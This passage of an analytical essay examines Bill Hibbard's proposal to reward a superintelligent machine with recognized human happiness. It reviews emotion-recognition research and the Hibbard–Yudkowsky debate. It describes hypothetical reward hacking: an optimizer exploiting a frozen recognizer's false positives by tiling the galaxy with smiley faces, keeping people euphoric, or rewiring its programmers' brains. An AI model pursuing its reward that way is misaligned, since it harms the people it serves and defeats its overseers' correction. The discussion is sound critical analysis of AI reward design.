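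The economist Amartya Sen described a way around this in 1970. When two outcomes are equally bad for the worst-off person, the comparison moves to the next worst-off person, and so on up. Carla's death would then count as a loss, but the machine would still have a reason to help Ben afterwards.

By 2006, Hibbard's rule was that the machine should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. This rule is less extreme, and one inconsolable person would not make the machine neglect everyone else. He did not specify how much more weight unhappiness should get. If the extra weight applied only to scores below zero, Carla, at 0.1, would get no priority over Ann, even though Carla clearly needs more help.

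The change also removed a safeguard Hibbard wanted. In 2005 he had written that helping the least happy would avoid the "tyranny of the majority", in which most people want to oppress a minority. That is right as long as the victims would be the least happy people, because no gain to the majority could make up for their loss. In 2008 he claimed the same advantage for giving unhappiness extra weight, but under that rule a large enough gain to the majority could still outweigh the victims' loss.

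Suppose that scores below zero count double, and that oppressing one man would lower his score from 0.5 to −0.3. The machine counts this as a loss of 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. If each of 99 neighbors gains 0.01 from oppressing him, their total gain is 0.99 and the machine protects him. With 200 such neighbors, the gain is 2.0 and the machine helps to oppress him. A heavier weight on negative scores would raise the number of neighbors needed, but Hibbard expected his machine to serve billions of people.

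In the conference paper, Hibbard expected machines to learn to balance people's interests with help from their human teachers, rather than settle all such conflicts by arithmetic. The 2006 list adds that the machine would model how people's interactions affect each person's happiness. Such a model could predict that the man would suffer and his neighbors would be pleased, but it would not determine how much his suffering should count against their pleasure. A good teacher might tell the machine that their pleasure should not count at all, but the reward would still include it.

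### Who counts?

The machine also has to know whose happiness to count. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that there was "pretty unanimous consensus" about what is human. That is true for nearly everyone we meet, but less so for fetuses and patients whose brains have stopped working, whose status people have debated for decades. If the machine averages happiness, the answer matters to everybody, because adding or removing anyone changes the average.

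In 2008, Hibbard widened the group to include "all other intelligent minds", since he expected people to alter their brains or move their minds into machines. This was consistent with his belief in equality, but it makes the problem of births much worse, because people have children slowly, whereas a computer can copy a program in seconds. If the machine made seven copies of a perfectly happy artificial mind, each scoring 1, the average for the copies together with Ann, Ben and Carla would be 0.86. The machine would earn a large reward without doing anything for the three of them. His rule against rewarding mere numbers does not prevent this, because the machine is rewarded for the copies' happiness.

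### A later defense of love

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Michael Prinzing, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, also proposes making love for humanity a machine's final goal. He does not cite Hibbard, but he begins with a danger in Hibbard's kind of reward. A machine told to maximize human happiness might put electrodes in everyone's brain and keep them in permanent euphoria. Prinzing would instead give a machine of roughly human intelligence the goal of loving humanity, expecting it to understand love better as it grows more intelligent.

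His idea of love is richer than Hibbard's. He draws on psychological studies in which people from different cultures named trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. He also cites research by Hegi and Bergner, whose subjects found it "very contradictory" to say that someone loves a person but does not care about that person's well-being for its own sake.

Hibbard's definition includes caring but not honesty or respect. If a comforting lie would keep a widower happier for the rest of his life, Hibbard's machine would have a reason to tell it, while Prinzing's would have a reason not to. Prinzing's machine would also hesitate to put him in Nozick's tank, because Prinzing considers autonomy part of well-being.

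Prinzing also deals better with malice. If Abe wants to see Bea destitute, someone who loves them both will not help him. If Abe and Bea each insist that their friend take sides, Prinzing thinks the most loving response is probably to withdraw from both and hope they reconcile. When people only want to live differently, the machine could give them separate places, with a free market for the hedge fund manager and a barter economy for the hermit.

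Like Hibbard's mother, this machine might overrule the people it loves. Prinzing says it would not give Bea a house by the sea if it judged that the house was not in her interests. He considers a religious zealot who sincerely believes that forcing someone to convert is good for them. He answers that the zealot is wrong about well-being and that a superintelligent machine would know better. He may be right, but people would have to trust the machine's judgment of their interests, whereas Hibbard had wanted to rely on their own judgment.

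Prinzing thinks that love also avoids the trouble with averages. He points out that "promoting" well-being could mean raising the total, the lowest level or the highest level, and he argues that loving people does not mean maximizing anything. Someone who killed a healthy man to give his organs to five patients could not plausibly claim to have loved him. This is a good reason to reject a simple sum. But Hibbard had also called his goal love, and he still had to decide how to combine people's happiness. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, loving them equally does not settle who should get it.

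People make such decisions, though Prinzing admits that nobody can spell out how. Engineers would still have to build this ability into the machine. Prinzing sets that difficulty aside by assuming that a way to teach machines concepts such as happiness and love has already been found. Hibbard's plan faced the difficulty from the start, because its first step was to teach machines to recognize happiness.

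## Recognizing happiness in faces, voices and behavior

When Hibbard wrote in 2002 that this first step "should not be difficult", he cited no research on emotion recognition, although psychologists and engineers had worked on the problem for years and computers could already recognize a deliberate smile in good light. Hibbard wanted to reward his machines for people's happiness, but a machine that can detect when someone looks happy may still be unable to detect whether that person is happy.

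### What computers could do in 2001

In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial expressions down into small movements called action units. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Together they make a Duchenne smile, which many psychologists regarded as the sign of real enjoyment. The system describes only the movements, so researchers must interpret them. Coding a five-second video by hand takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026).

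Computers had the potential to do this work faster. In *Affective Computing* (1997), the MIT engineer Rosalind Picard argued that computers would serve people better if they could recognize emotions, and the book's title became the name of the field. She distinguished a person's expression, which a computer can measure, from the emotional state behind it, which it has to infer.

In 2000 Takeo Kanade, Jeffrey Cohn and Yingli Tian presented the Cohn–Kanade database, which provides examples for programs that learn to recognize facial expressions. Its public version contained 486 short films of 97 people's faces. An experimenter told each person which expression to make, and each film ran from a neutral face to the full expression. Researchers still use an enlarged version, CK+, which holds 593 posed sequences from 123 people according to *OpenAHBU* (2026), a paper that presents a toolkit for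 analyzing faces.

The following year, the same three researchers described a program that recognized action units. It located the eyes, brows, cheeks and mouth in the first picture of a film, and a person then corrected the outlines by hand. The program followed these features through the film and turned their movements into numbers. For example, if a mouth was 50 pixels wide at rest and 60 pixels wide in the last picture, its relative change in width was

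(60 − 50) / 50 = 0.2.

The program fed such numbers into a small neural network. The network learned from films that trained coders had labeled with action units. Given a new face, it produced a list of action units. A simple rule could infer an emotion from this list, for example by counting units 6 and 12 together as happiness. The researchers reported average recognition rates of about 96% for action units in both the upper and the lower face.

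Programs that recognized emotion in speech worked similarly, using measurements such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Around 2000 Valery Petrushin, who wanted to detect upset callers in call centers, had thirty amateur actors record 700 short utterances in a happy, angry, sad, frightened or normal voice. His best neural networks identified the intended emotion about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for human listeners.

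These results support Hibbard's optimism about simple cases. But the people in the films were following instructions, and the speakers were acting. Someone acting happy makes it as obvious as he can, which people don't usually do when they are happy in everyday life.

### How a program learns from observers

Today's programs learn for themselves which patterns of pixels matter, instead of depending on measurements that an engineer has chosen, such as the width of the mouth. Most of their examples come from the Internet or films. Researchers did not ask the people in these pictures to make particular expressions, so someone has to label the pictures afterward. *Faces or Models?* (2026), a study of why programs recognize some age groups' expressions better than others, describes two of the main collections. About 40 annotators labeled each of the roughly 30,000 images in the Real-world Affective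 Faces Database (RAF-DB). AffectNet has more than a million images, of which people labeled about 450,000 by hand.

For each picture, a typical network computes a score *z*ᵢ for every emotion *i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

During training it adjusts itself to reduce the error

−Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of annotators who chose emotion *i*. This error is smallest when each *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ. Suppose seven out of ten annotators call a woman's face happy and the other three call it neutral. The network does best if it gives "happy" a probability of 0.7 and "neutral" 0.3, whatever the woman was feeling. Many developers keep only the most popular label for each picture, and their networks learn to predict what the largest group of annotators would say.

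### Recognition in 2026

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 167 studies of such programs. The table shows the highest scores the paper lists for some well-known test sets. Each score is the percentage of cases in which a program chose the labeled emotion.

| Test set | Material | Categories | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | Laboratory videos, mostly posed | 6 | 92.50% |
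| Oulu-CASIA | Laboratory videos, posed | 6 | 92.50% |
| RAF-DB | Photographs from the Internet | 7 | 92.57% |
| AffectNet | Photographs from the Internet | 7 | 68.37% |
| DFEW | Film clips | 7 | 77.51% |
| MAFW | Video clips from outside the laboratory | 11 | 58.45% |
| FERV39k | Video clips from outside the laboratory | 7 | 52.56% |

These scores come from studies that used different training data and procedures, so small differences mean little. Still, programs do much better on laboratory videos than on other videos. Happiness is usually the easiest emotion to recognize, and Hibbard mainly needed to separate happy people from unhappy ones, so a recognizer for his purpose would probably score above these averages.

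On AffectNet, part of the trouble is that people disagree about the labels. When two annotators judged the same image, they chose the same category only 60.7% of the time. It may seem odd that a program can match the labels more often than that, but the arithmetic allows it. Suppose that 70% of annotators would call a certain photograph happy and 30% would call it neutral. Two annotators will agree with probability

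0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

while a program that always answers "happy" will match an annotator 70% of the time. Such a program has learned what the typical annotator thinks, and more training on the same labels cannot teach it much else. Georgiou and colleagues suspect that disagreement of this kind has put a ceiling on the scores.

Scores also fall when a program is tested on faces from a different collection than the one it trained on. A program called S2D reached 92.21% on RAF-DB after training on other images from RAF-DB, but only 76.16% after training on AffectNet. Its score on AffectNet fell from 66.42% to 47.57% when it trained on RAF-DB instead. Hibbard expected one recognizer to work for everybody, so this weakness would matter more to him than a slightly higher score on faces from the training collection.

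Emotion in natural speech remains difficult for programs to recognize. The MSP-Podcast collection contains podcast excerpts that listeners have labeled by emotion. In a 2024 competition, programs had to sort these excerpts into eight emotional categories, and the leading teams scored about 0.35 on a measure that gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. In a similar competition in 2025, the leading scores were a little above 0.4.

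Combining channels can help, since a flat voice might reveal that a smile is forced. The program that scored 77.51% on DFEW used both sound and pictures, although the best program that used only pictures scored nearly as well, at 76.03%. An article in Communications of the ACM (2018) explains that developers also combine faces with body language, heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin. However, Georgiou and colleagues point out that large collections with good labels for all these signals are still scarce.

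Programs built on large language models can now try to recognize emotions without training on a test set's own labels. Emotion-LLaMA scored 59.37% on DFEW this way. Engineers in 2001 would have found that remarkable, and it makes Hibbard's claim seem more plausible than it did then.

### Acting and reacting

The people in film clips are mostly actors, so a high score on DFEW may be a poor predictor of how a program would do with people at home. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight commercial programs on 467 videos of posed expressions, made on request, and 470 videos of spontaneous ones, made by students reacting to scenes from films and television. The programs chose the labeled emotion in 48% to 62% of cases, and 14 human observers did better. The two best programs came close to the observers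 on posed faces, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones.

Dupré and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which the software recognized 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognized 88% and 79%. Developers have improved their software since then. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports that people also find spontaneous expressions harder to recognize, and that the software it tested tended to confuse the same emotions as people did. A recognizer that imitates human observers will also copy their mistakes.

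Even with the spontaneous videos, Dupré's comparison tested whether the programs matched the labels people had given the videos, not whether they identified what the students felt. The creators of that collection had watched each video and decided which emotion it showed. If a student laughed out of embarrassment and they labeled her happy, a program had to label her happy to be scored correct.

### Asking the people themselves

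A few researchers use people's own reports as labels. In the Hume-Reaction collection, people reacted to videos on camera and rated how strongly they felt each of seven reactions, including amusement and fear. Researchers score programs by the correlation between their predictions and these ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Georgiou and colleagues list a 2025 program with an average correlation of 0.531.

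If the program's estimates and people's ratings both followed a bell curve, a correlation of *r* would put them on the same side of the average with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π.

For *r* = 0.531 this is about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. If the program estimated that a viewer was more amused than average, the viewer would agree about two-thirds of the time.

This figure is not directly comparable with the 92% on RAF-DB, because rating the strength of seven reactions is harder than choosing one word for a face, and people use rating scales differently. But self-reports fit Hibbard's democratic argument much better than labels from annotators, who are strangers judging someone else's feelings.

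Self-reports also have faults. A man may claim to be enjoying his daughter's violin recital because he thinks he ought to be. Some people don't notice their feelings, and others have trouble putting them into words. Hibbard's engineers could reduce the first problem by promising to keep people's answers private, but they could not observe people's feelings directly to check the answers.

### Do faces show what people feel?

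Better labels would help only as far as faces, voices and behavior show whether someone is happy. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions, including happiness. They examined how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether people also make that face when they don't.

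To assess how reliably facial expressions accompany emotions, Barrett and colleagues drew on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The average correlation between the strength of the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.32, and averages for individual emotions ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. In studies that counted expressions, people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues judged this weak evidence at best. They accepted that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but concluded that nobody should diagnose an emotion from a face alone.

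They could say much less about how often people make the same faces without the emotion, because most studies did not report it. For a recognizer this is a serious gap. Suppose a hotel receptionist is happy half the time at work. She smiles at 90% of guests when she is happy and at 80% when she is not, because smiling is part of the job. If a guest sees her smile, the probability that she is happy is

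(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The guest has learned almost nothing, even though she nearly always smiles when she is happy.

The 2019 figures came from an early version of an analysis by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The published version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), reported an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for full expressions alone and 0.23 with partial ones included. The average correlation was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with the expected facial expressions.

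*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same results support a reliable link between emotions and facial expressions, because the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, and that including more studies would have made the effects larger.

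Both sides agree that smiling and happiness are associated, but they judge the strength of the association by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychologist who wants to know whether smiling is related to happiness at all. But by the formula above, a person's smile and her happiness would fall on the same side of the average only about 60% of the time, which is not reliable enough for a machine that has to decide whether a particular person is happy.

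Hibbard could answer that his machine would observe each person for years, so it could compare how a quiet man looks today with how he usually looks instead of judging him from one smile. This is a good reply, and critics of the 2021 analysis strengthen it by objecting that the analysis excluded studies comparing the same person at different times. Repeated observation would average out random errors, but it would not correct a constant one, such as mistaking the receptionist's professional smile for happiness, unless the machine had some other way to find out how she felt.

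There is also no conclusive test of what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion in these studies depends on the judgment of the participant, an observer or a scientist who assumed, for example, that a film would make people sad. Bodily measurements cannot replace these judgments because they do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Accuracy in these studies therefore means agreement between judgments. A low correlation may mean that the face is a poor guide to the feeling, or that people described their feelings badly.

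### Happiness without a smile

Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They told these stories to a camera, alone in a room, and then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Smiling was distinctive for only eight emotions, including amusement, elation and tenderness. Nine others had different distinctive movements, such as raised eyebrows for hope and a raised chin for determination. The researchers found no distinctive movement for the remaining five, which included admiration and awe.

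Hopeful people may still smile. The researchers compared positive emotions only with one another, so they would not have counted a smile as distinctive if it was equally common in all of them. The effects were also small. But a recognizer that relied mainly on smiles would tend to rate amusement higher than hope, and a machine rewarded by it might do more for a man watching a comedy than for one whose cancer treatment is starting to work.

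Manokara and colleagues left out calm and peacefulness because these feelings last longer than a typical emotion. Life satisfaction, Hibbard's later target, lasts longer still. A woman who is satisfied with her marriage has no lasting facial expression that shows it, so a recognizer would have to infer it from what she says and how she lives. Hibbard was wise to include behavior as well as faces and voices, but the research on faces gives little reason to think that recognizing satisfaction from behavior would be easy.

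The study also tested a commercial program, FaceReader, against a trained human coder. Of the 25 facial actions that the program scored, only ten matched the coder's judgments well enough for the researchers to use. Smiling and cheek-raising were among the ten, so the program did well on the actions Hibbard would have needed most. There was only one coder, so some of the mismatches may have been the coder's errors.

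### Smiles without happiness

Psychologists knew long before 2001 that smiles can mislead. Ekman and Friesen published "Felt, False, and Miserable Smiles" in 1982. People use false smiles to suggest pleasure they don't feel. With a miserable smile, they admit that they are unhappy but show that they can bear it, like a patient smiling at the dentist while gripping the arms of the chair.

Studies of winning athletes show that smiling depends strongly on company. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, and in the first study all eight did so while interacting with somebody. Interaction with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were. A machine that judged happiness by these smiles might have concluded that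 most of the fighters were not happy to have won.

A better recognizer could catch some false smiles. Deliberate and spontaneous smiles often differ in timing and in the muscles involved, according to *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*. Human observers can use such clues. In *The role of emotion-related individual differences in enjoyment and masking smile judgment*, participants said "really happy" more often about enjoyment smiles than about smiles that contained traces of anger, sadness, fear or disgust. A program trained on careful observers' labels would therefore learn something about smiles that hide other emotions.

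In a test described in *Viewing Natural vs. Urban Images and Emotional Facial Expressions*, the program FACET was worse than human observers at distinguishing happy faces from smiles with unhappy eyes. Newer programs may do better, but wrinkles around the eyes don't prove that someone is happy, because people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose. Barrett and colleagues add that such smiles often signal friendliness or submission. If an employee laughs at his boss's joke to be polite, the boss, the annotator and the program may all mistake the laugh for happiness.

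Cultural differences make the labels even less reliable. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined many studies in 2002 and found that people are generally better at recognizing emotions in members of their own cultural group. Cultures also differ in which emotions they expect people to show, and in some, good manners require people to hide annoyance and exaggerate pleasure to keep a gathering harmonious. Annotators in Ohio who label the face of a dinner guest in Osaka may therefore mistake her politeness for delight.

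Engineers should recruit annotators from every culture. This would make the recognizer better at predicting how a guest's neighbors would describe her. But if she is hiding annoyance, her neighbors may be just as willing to leave it hidden, and the recognizer would learn from their labels to overlook it.

### People who know a machine is reading them

In an experiment from the early 1970s, Ekman and Friesen showed unpleasant films to students in Japan and the United States. They reported that the two groups made similar faces when they watched alone. When an experimenter sat with them during equally unpleasant films, the Japanese students were more likely to cover their disgust with a smile.

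A camera may be enough to change people's expressions. Manokara and colleagues gave their participants a private room but thought some might still have held back because they knew they were being recorded. Hibbard's machine would give people much more reason to change their expressions, because it would talk to them constantly and act on what it saw. They would soon notice which expressions brought results.

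Employers already reward workers for their facial expressions. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how an airline trained its flight attendants to smile as if they meant it, and some found it hard to stop after work. Passengers could not easily tell whether an attendant was enjoying the flight.

Hibbard's machine might give people reasons to look more or less happy than they were. He wanted it to put its effort where people needed it most, so a man who wanted a bigger apartment could improve his chances by looking miserable, and a widow who wanted to be left alone might smile until the machine turned to someone else. This would take little cunning, since even small children learn that crying brings a parent. The people in the training photographs, by contrast, had nothing to gain from how a program classified their faces.

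A superintelligent machine might see through much of this by comparing a person's face with all its other information about that person. But its recognizer would come from much simpler machines, which would have to learn from the labels people could give them.

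## Building the recognizer in as a fixed reward

Hibbard's plan would use the recognizer's output as the reward for a far more powerful machine, so misjudging a few faces could do more harm than it would in a program that only sorts photographs. When he wrote in 2001 of hard-wiring the recognizer, he meant that it would not change afterward. His best-known dispute with Yudkowsky was about what such a machine would do with the recognizer's mistakes.

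### The design in symbols

Hibbard described the design only in words, so any formula for it is a reconstruction. It has two stages.

The first is supervised learning from examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* shows a person and *y* is 1 if the labelers call that person happy and 0 if they call the person unhappy. It looks for the function *h* that makes the total error

Σᵢ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

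as small as possible, where *L* is a penalty for disagreeing with a label. The engineers then freeze *h*, so nothing that happens later can change it.

In the second stage, the powerful machine watches *m* people. If *x*ₖ(*t*) is what it sees and hears of person *k* at time *t*, its reward is

*r*ₜ = *G*(*h*(*x*₁(*t*)), …, *h*(*x*ₘ(*t*))),

where *G* is the rule for combining people's scores. The machine learns whatever behavior makes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … as large as possible. This version leaves out the forecasts of future happiness that Hibbard wanted to add to the reward.

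Real happiness affects this design only through the labels on the training examples. After training, the machine earns reward for high values of *h*, whatever causes them. Training tests *h* only on the examples. The machine, however, will look for any situation it can bring about in which *h* is high, including situations unlike all the examples. It may then find a false positive, where *h* is high although nobody is happy.

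Even a very rare false positive can matter. The machine might have a million plans to choose from, and *h* might score all but one correctly. The best of those would make people quite happy and score 0.9, while the misjudged plan would make nobody happy but score 1. An engineer who tested *h* on randomly chosen plans would find it right 99.9999% of the time, but the machine would choose the misjudged plan every time.

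### Mannequins and smiley faces

In a May 2003 message to the SL4 list, which Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky raised this kind of objection. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and gestures. A drug that kept people euphoric would satisfy it too, though that is a different problem because the people would be real. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried.

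Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a simple loop of stimulus and response, which has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it that happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies start out liking their mothers' warmth, milk and smiles, and their feelings grow richer as they learn. Hibbard himself liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but he never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

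The example assumes what it is supposed to explain. Hibbard would reject the recording because he cares about his wife and listens to her voice to learn how she is. The machine's reward, however, depends on the voice itself. With a better model of the world, the machine would know exactly what a doll is, but *h* would still give the doll the same score.

Hibbard also pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument applies to any definition that ties a value to something a machine can sense. He accused Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute, of avoiding the problem only by leaving its own value terms undefined, so that designers could interpret them however they liked. This is a fair complaint about vague guidelines, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to Hibbard's definition, even if it applies to every other definition of this kind.

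In a 2006 draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a machine with Hibbard's reward would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied on 5 June that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build hard-wired recognition more accurate than a human's, and that this recognition would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures.

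This reply implicitly changed the plan, from having relatively simple machines do the learning to making the recognizer as advanced as the machine that would use it. That would be safer, but engineers could no longer finish the recognizer early and take their time testing it.

Yudkowsky answered on 6 June, in a message Hibbard later posted online. He thought Hibbard was imagining a machine that looks over its program, notices that the programmers meant something else, and hands the program back. He objected that "The AI *is* the code," so a machine whose code counts smiley faces as happy people has no other goals to consult.

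He also explained why training would not reveal the mistake. A young machine cannot cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers can never punish it for doing so. By the time it can, their frowns count for little against so many smiley faces. If *G* is an average, for example, and a million billion smiley faces score 1 while eight billion miserable people score 0, the average is about 0.999992. A rule that followed only the least happy person would prevent this particular failure, because the smiley faces would not raise that person's score.

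### Two rules that fit the same examples

On 7 June, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky replied with a small example in a message of 12 June, which Hibbard posted. Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Magical Categories* gave a better version that included frowning faces. A machine learns from eleven labeled pictures, grows into a superintelligence, and is then given eleven new ones. The table compares two rules it might have learned. Rule A counts smiling human faces, and Rule B counts anything shaped like a smiling face.

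| Pictures | Number | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | |
| Smiles | 3 | yes | yes |
| Frowns | 4 | no | no |
| Cats | 2 | no | no |
| Boat and car | 2 | no | no |
| **New** | | | |
| Smile | 1 | yes | yes |
| Frowns | 2 | no | no |
| Cats | 2 | no | no |
| Galaxies | 2 | no | no |
| Tiny factories | 2 | no | no |
| Molecular smiley faces | 2 | no | yes |

Both rules label all eleven training pictures correctly, so the engineers cannot tell from those pictures which rule the machine has learned. The rules disagree only about the two molecular smiley faces. So few errors would be acceptable in an accuracy test, but a machine rewarded under Rule B could keep increasing its reward by making more molecular smiley faces.

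These are only two of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to sort the new pictures, all of which are compatible with the training labels. Yudkowsky did the calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two piles. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining ways, but a learner with no other information would have to see every possible image before only one way was left.

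A learner therefore needs a built-in preference among the rules that fit, called an inductive bias. A preference for simpler rules is often sensible, but here it could favor Rule B, since a program can detect two dots and a curve without any information about people.

Telling a smiley face from a human one is easy, as both men agreed. A trivial program could do it by checking whether the two pictures have the same pixels. But the machine also has to classify them differently, which requires treating the difference as important. Whether a difference is important depends on the purpose of the sorting. Someone sorting paintings into smiling and frowning faces would probably put the Mona Lisa with the smiles, even though he knows she is only paint, but he would leave her out if he were looking for people to invite to dinner.

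Hibbard accepted part of this on 15 June. He had written that the machine should recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human does. Yudkowsky suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead, and Hibbard agreed that this was better.

### The story of the tanks

In his draft chapter, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, which supposedly wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. When the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the results were no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

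This may never have happened. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had seen several versions of the story but never found an original source, and he called it a parable that might or might not be fact. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, which disagree about the details, and concluded that the story is probably a legend. In his messages of June 2006, Hibbard treated the experiments as real and objected only that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network.

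Researchers have since documented real failures similar to the one in the tank story. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, a useful clue because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' collections than in others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

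Yudkowsky also pointed out that if the army had wanted to detect cloudy days, it could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and a tank detector would have been the wrong result. Both rules fit the photographs, so a bigger network would not help identify the one the army wants. Hibbard was right that a different algorithm might choose better, but he had not named one, and it would have to favor the intended rule on some basis other than the examples.

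### What Hibbard could say for himself

Hibbard's appeal to human consensus was a better answer than his complaint about neural networks. Since children learn to sort animals as other people do, human brains must have biases that usually lead them to the intended rule. Hibbard saw no reason why a superintelligent machine should be worse at this, and he noted that human consensus is very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

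Modern programs partly support Hibbard. They have learned from so many pictures and so much text that they can easily explain the difference between a smiley badge and a happy person, so the smiley face now looks like a poor example.

But Yudkowsky's argument requires only a false positive that the machine can find, even if no person would think of it. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for such cases in 2015. They bred images by computer, keeping the ones that object-recognition networks scored highest. Some of these images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the networks labeled them as particular animals or objects with more than 99% confidence. Hibbard's machine would do a similar search with far more ability, using real matter instead of pixels.

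Consensus also fails when technology produces cases that people have never had to judge. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should stop keeping her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine what to do in her case, because nobody then had to consider one like it. Hibbard's claim covered only cases on which people agree, and a superintelligent machine might produce unclear cases much faster than people could settle them.

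In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a smiley face from a human face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

The assumptions would contradict each other if one part of the machine did both jobs. In the 2001 design, the powerful machine does the planning and the frozen recognizer determines what counts as success, so the machine can plan brilliantly while the recognizer makes silly mistakes. Human taste works similarly. Sweetness evolved as a sign of sugar, but saccharin tastes sweet too. A chemist who knows that saccharin contains no sugar still tastes the sweetness and may buy diet cola because of it. She could even use her knowledge to make saccharin herself.

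In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), Loosemore developed Hibbard's charge further. Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong and that its concepts were imprecise. If its programmers told it that covering the galaxy with smiley faces was obviously an error, it would have strong evidence that it had made a mistake. To continue, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not. Loosemore thought a machine that could ignore such a contradiction would have ignored others throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

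A reader of the essay pointed out the weakness in Loosemore's argument. If engineers program a machine to maximize some quantity B001, and it discovers that they would have preferred B002, it has no reason to switch. It can correctly believe that they wanted something else without contradicting its goal or making a mistake in its reasoning. The argument works for a machine that is trying to do what its programmers meant, but the dispute was about how to build such a machine.

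Loosemore also proposed, as a safeguard, that the machine check its plans with the programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had considered this in a 2011 paper and worried that a machine rewarded for its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before asking permission, and said designers could rank efficiency below the duty to ask. The safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the programmers understanding a plan well enough to refuse it, and Hibbard expected that people would be unable to understand such a machine's thoughts.

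Loosemore expected machines to behave more safely if their goals emerged from many weak constraints, as he thought human goals do, than if they reasoned logically from a single explicit goal. No one had built a complete machine of the first kind when he wrote. Today's large neural networks resemble that kind more than the logical machines he criticized, but they too exploit mistakes in their rewards.

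### Which text to criticize

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of the proposal. Yudkowsky explained in the message of 6 June that he had read Hibbard's book online and then looked for the same ideas in a journal, because people write more carefully for journals than for mailing lists. He said he had found them in "a peer-reviewed AI journal", and in 2008 he repeated that the journal was peer-reviewed.

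This appears to be wrong. Hibbard called the 2001 text a column in its first sentence, and it appeared in a computer graphics newsletter. In *Goodbye*, his last piece for the newsletter's VisFiles column, Hibbard (2003) recalled writing the column and inviting others to contribute. He thanked three people for editorial support and did not mention referees. He does not seem to have corrected Yudkowsky, though, and he called the text a "paper" himself. The mistake makes the column sound more authoritative than it was, but it does not make the criticism unfair, since Hibbard defended the same idea at book length.

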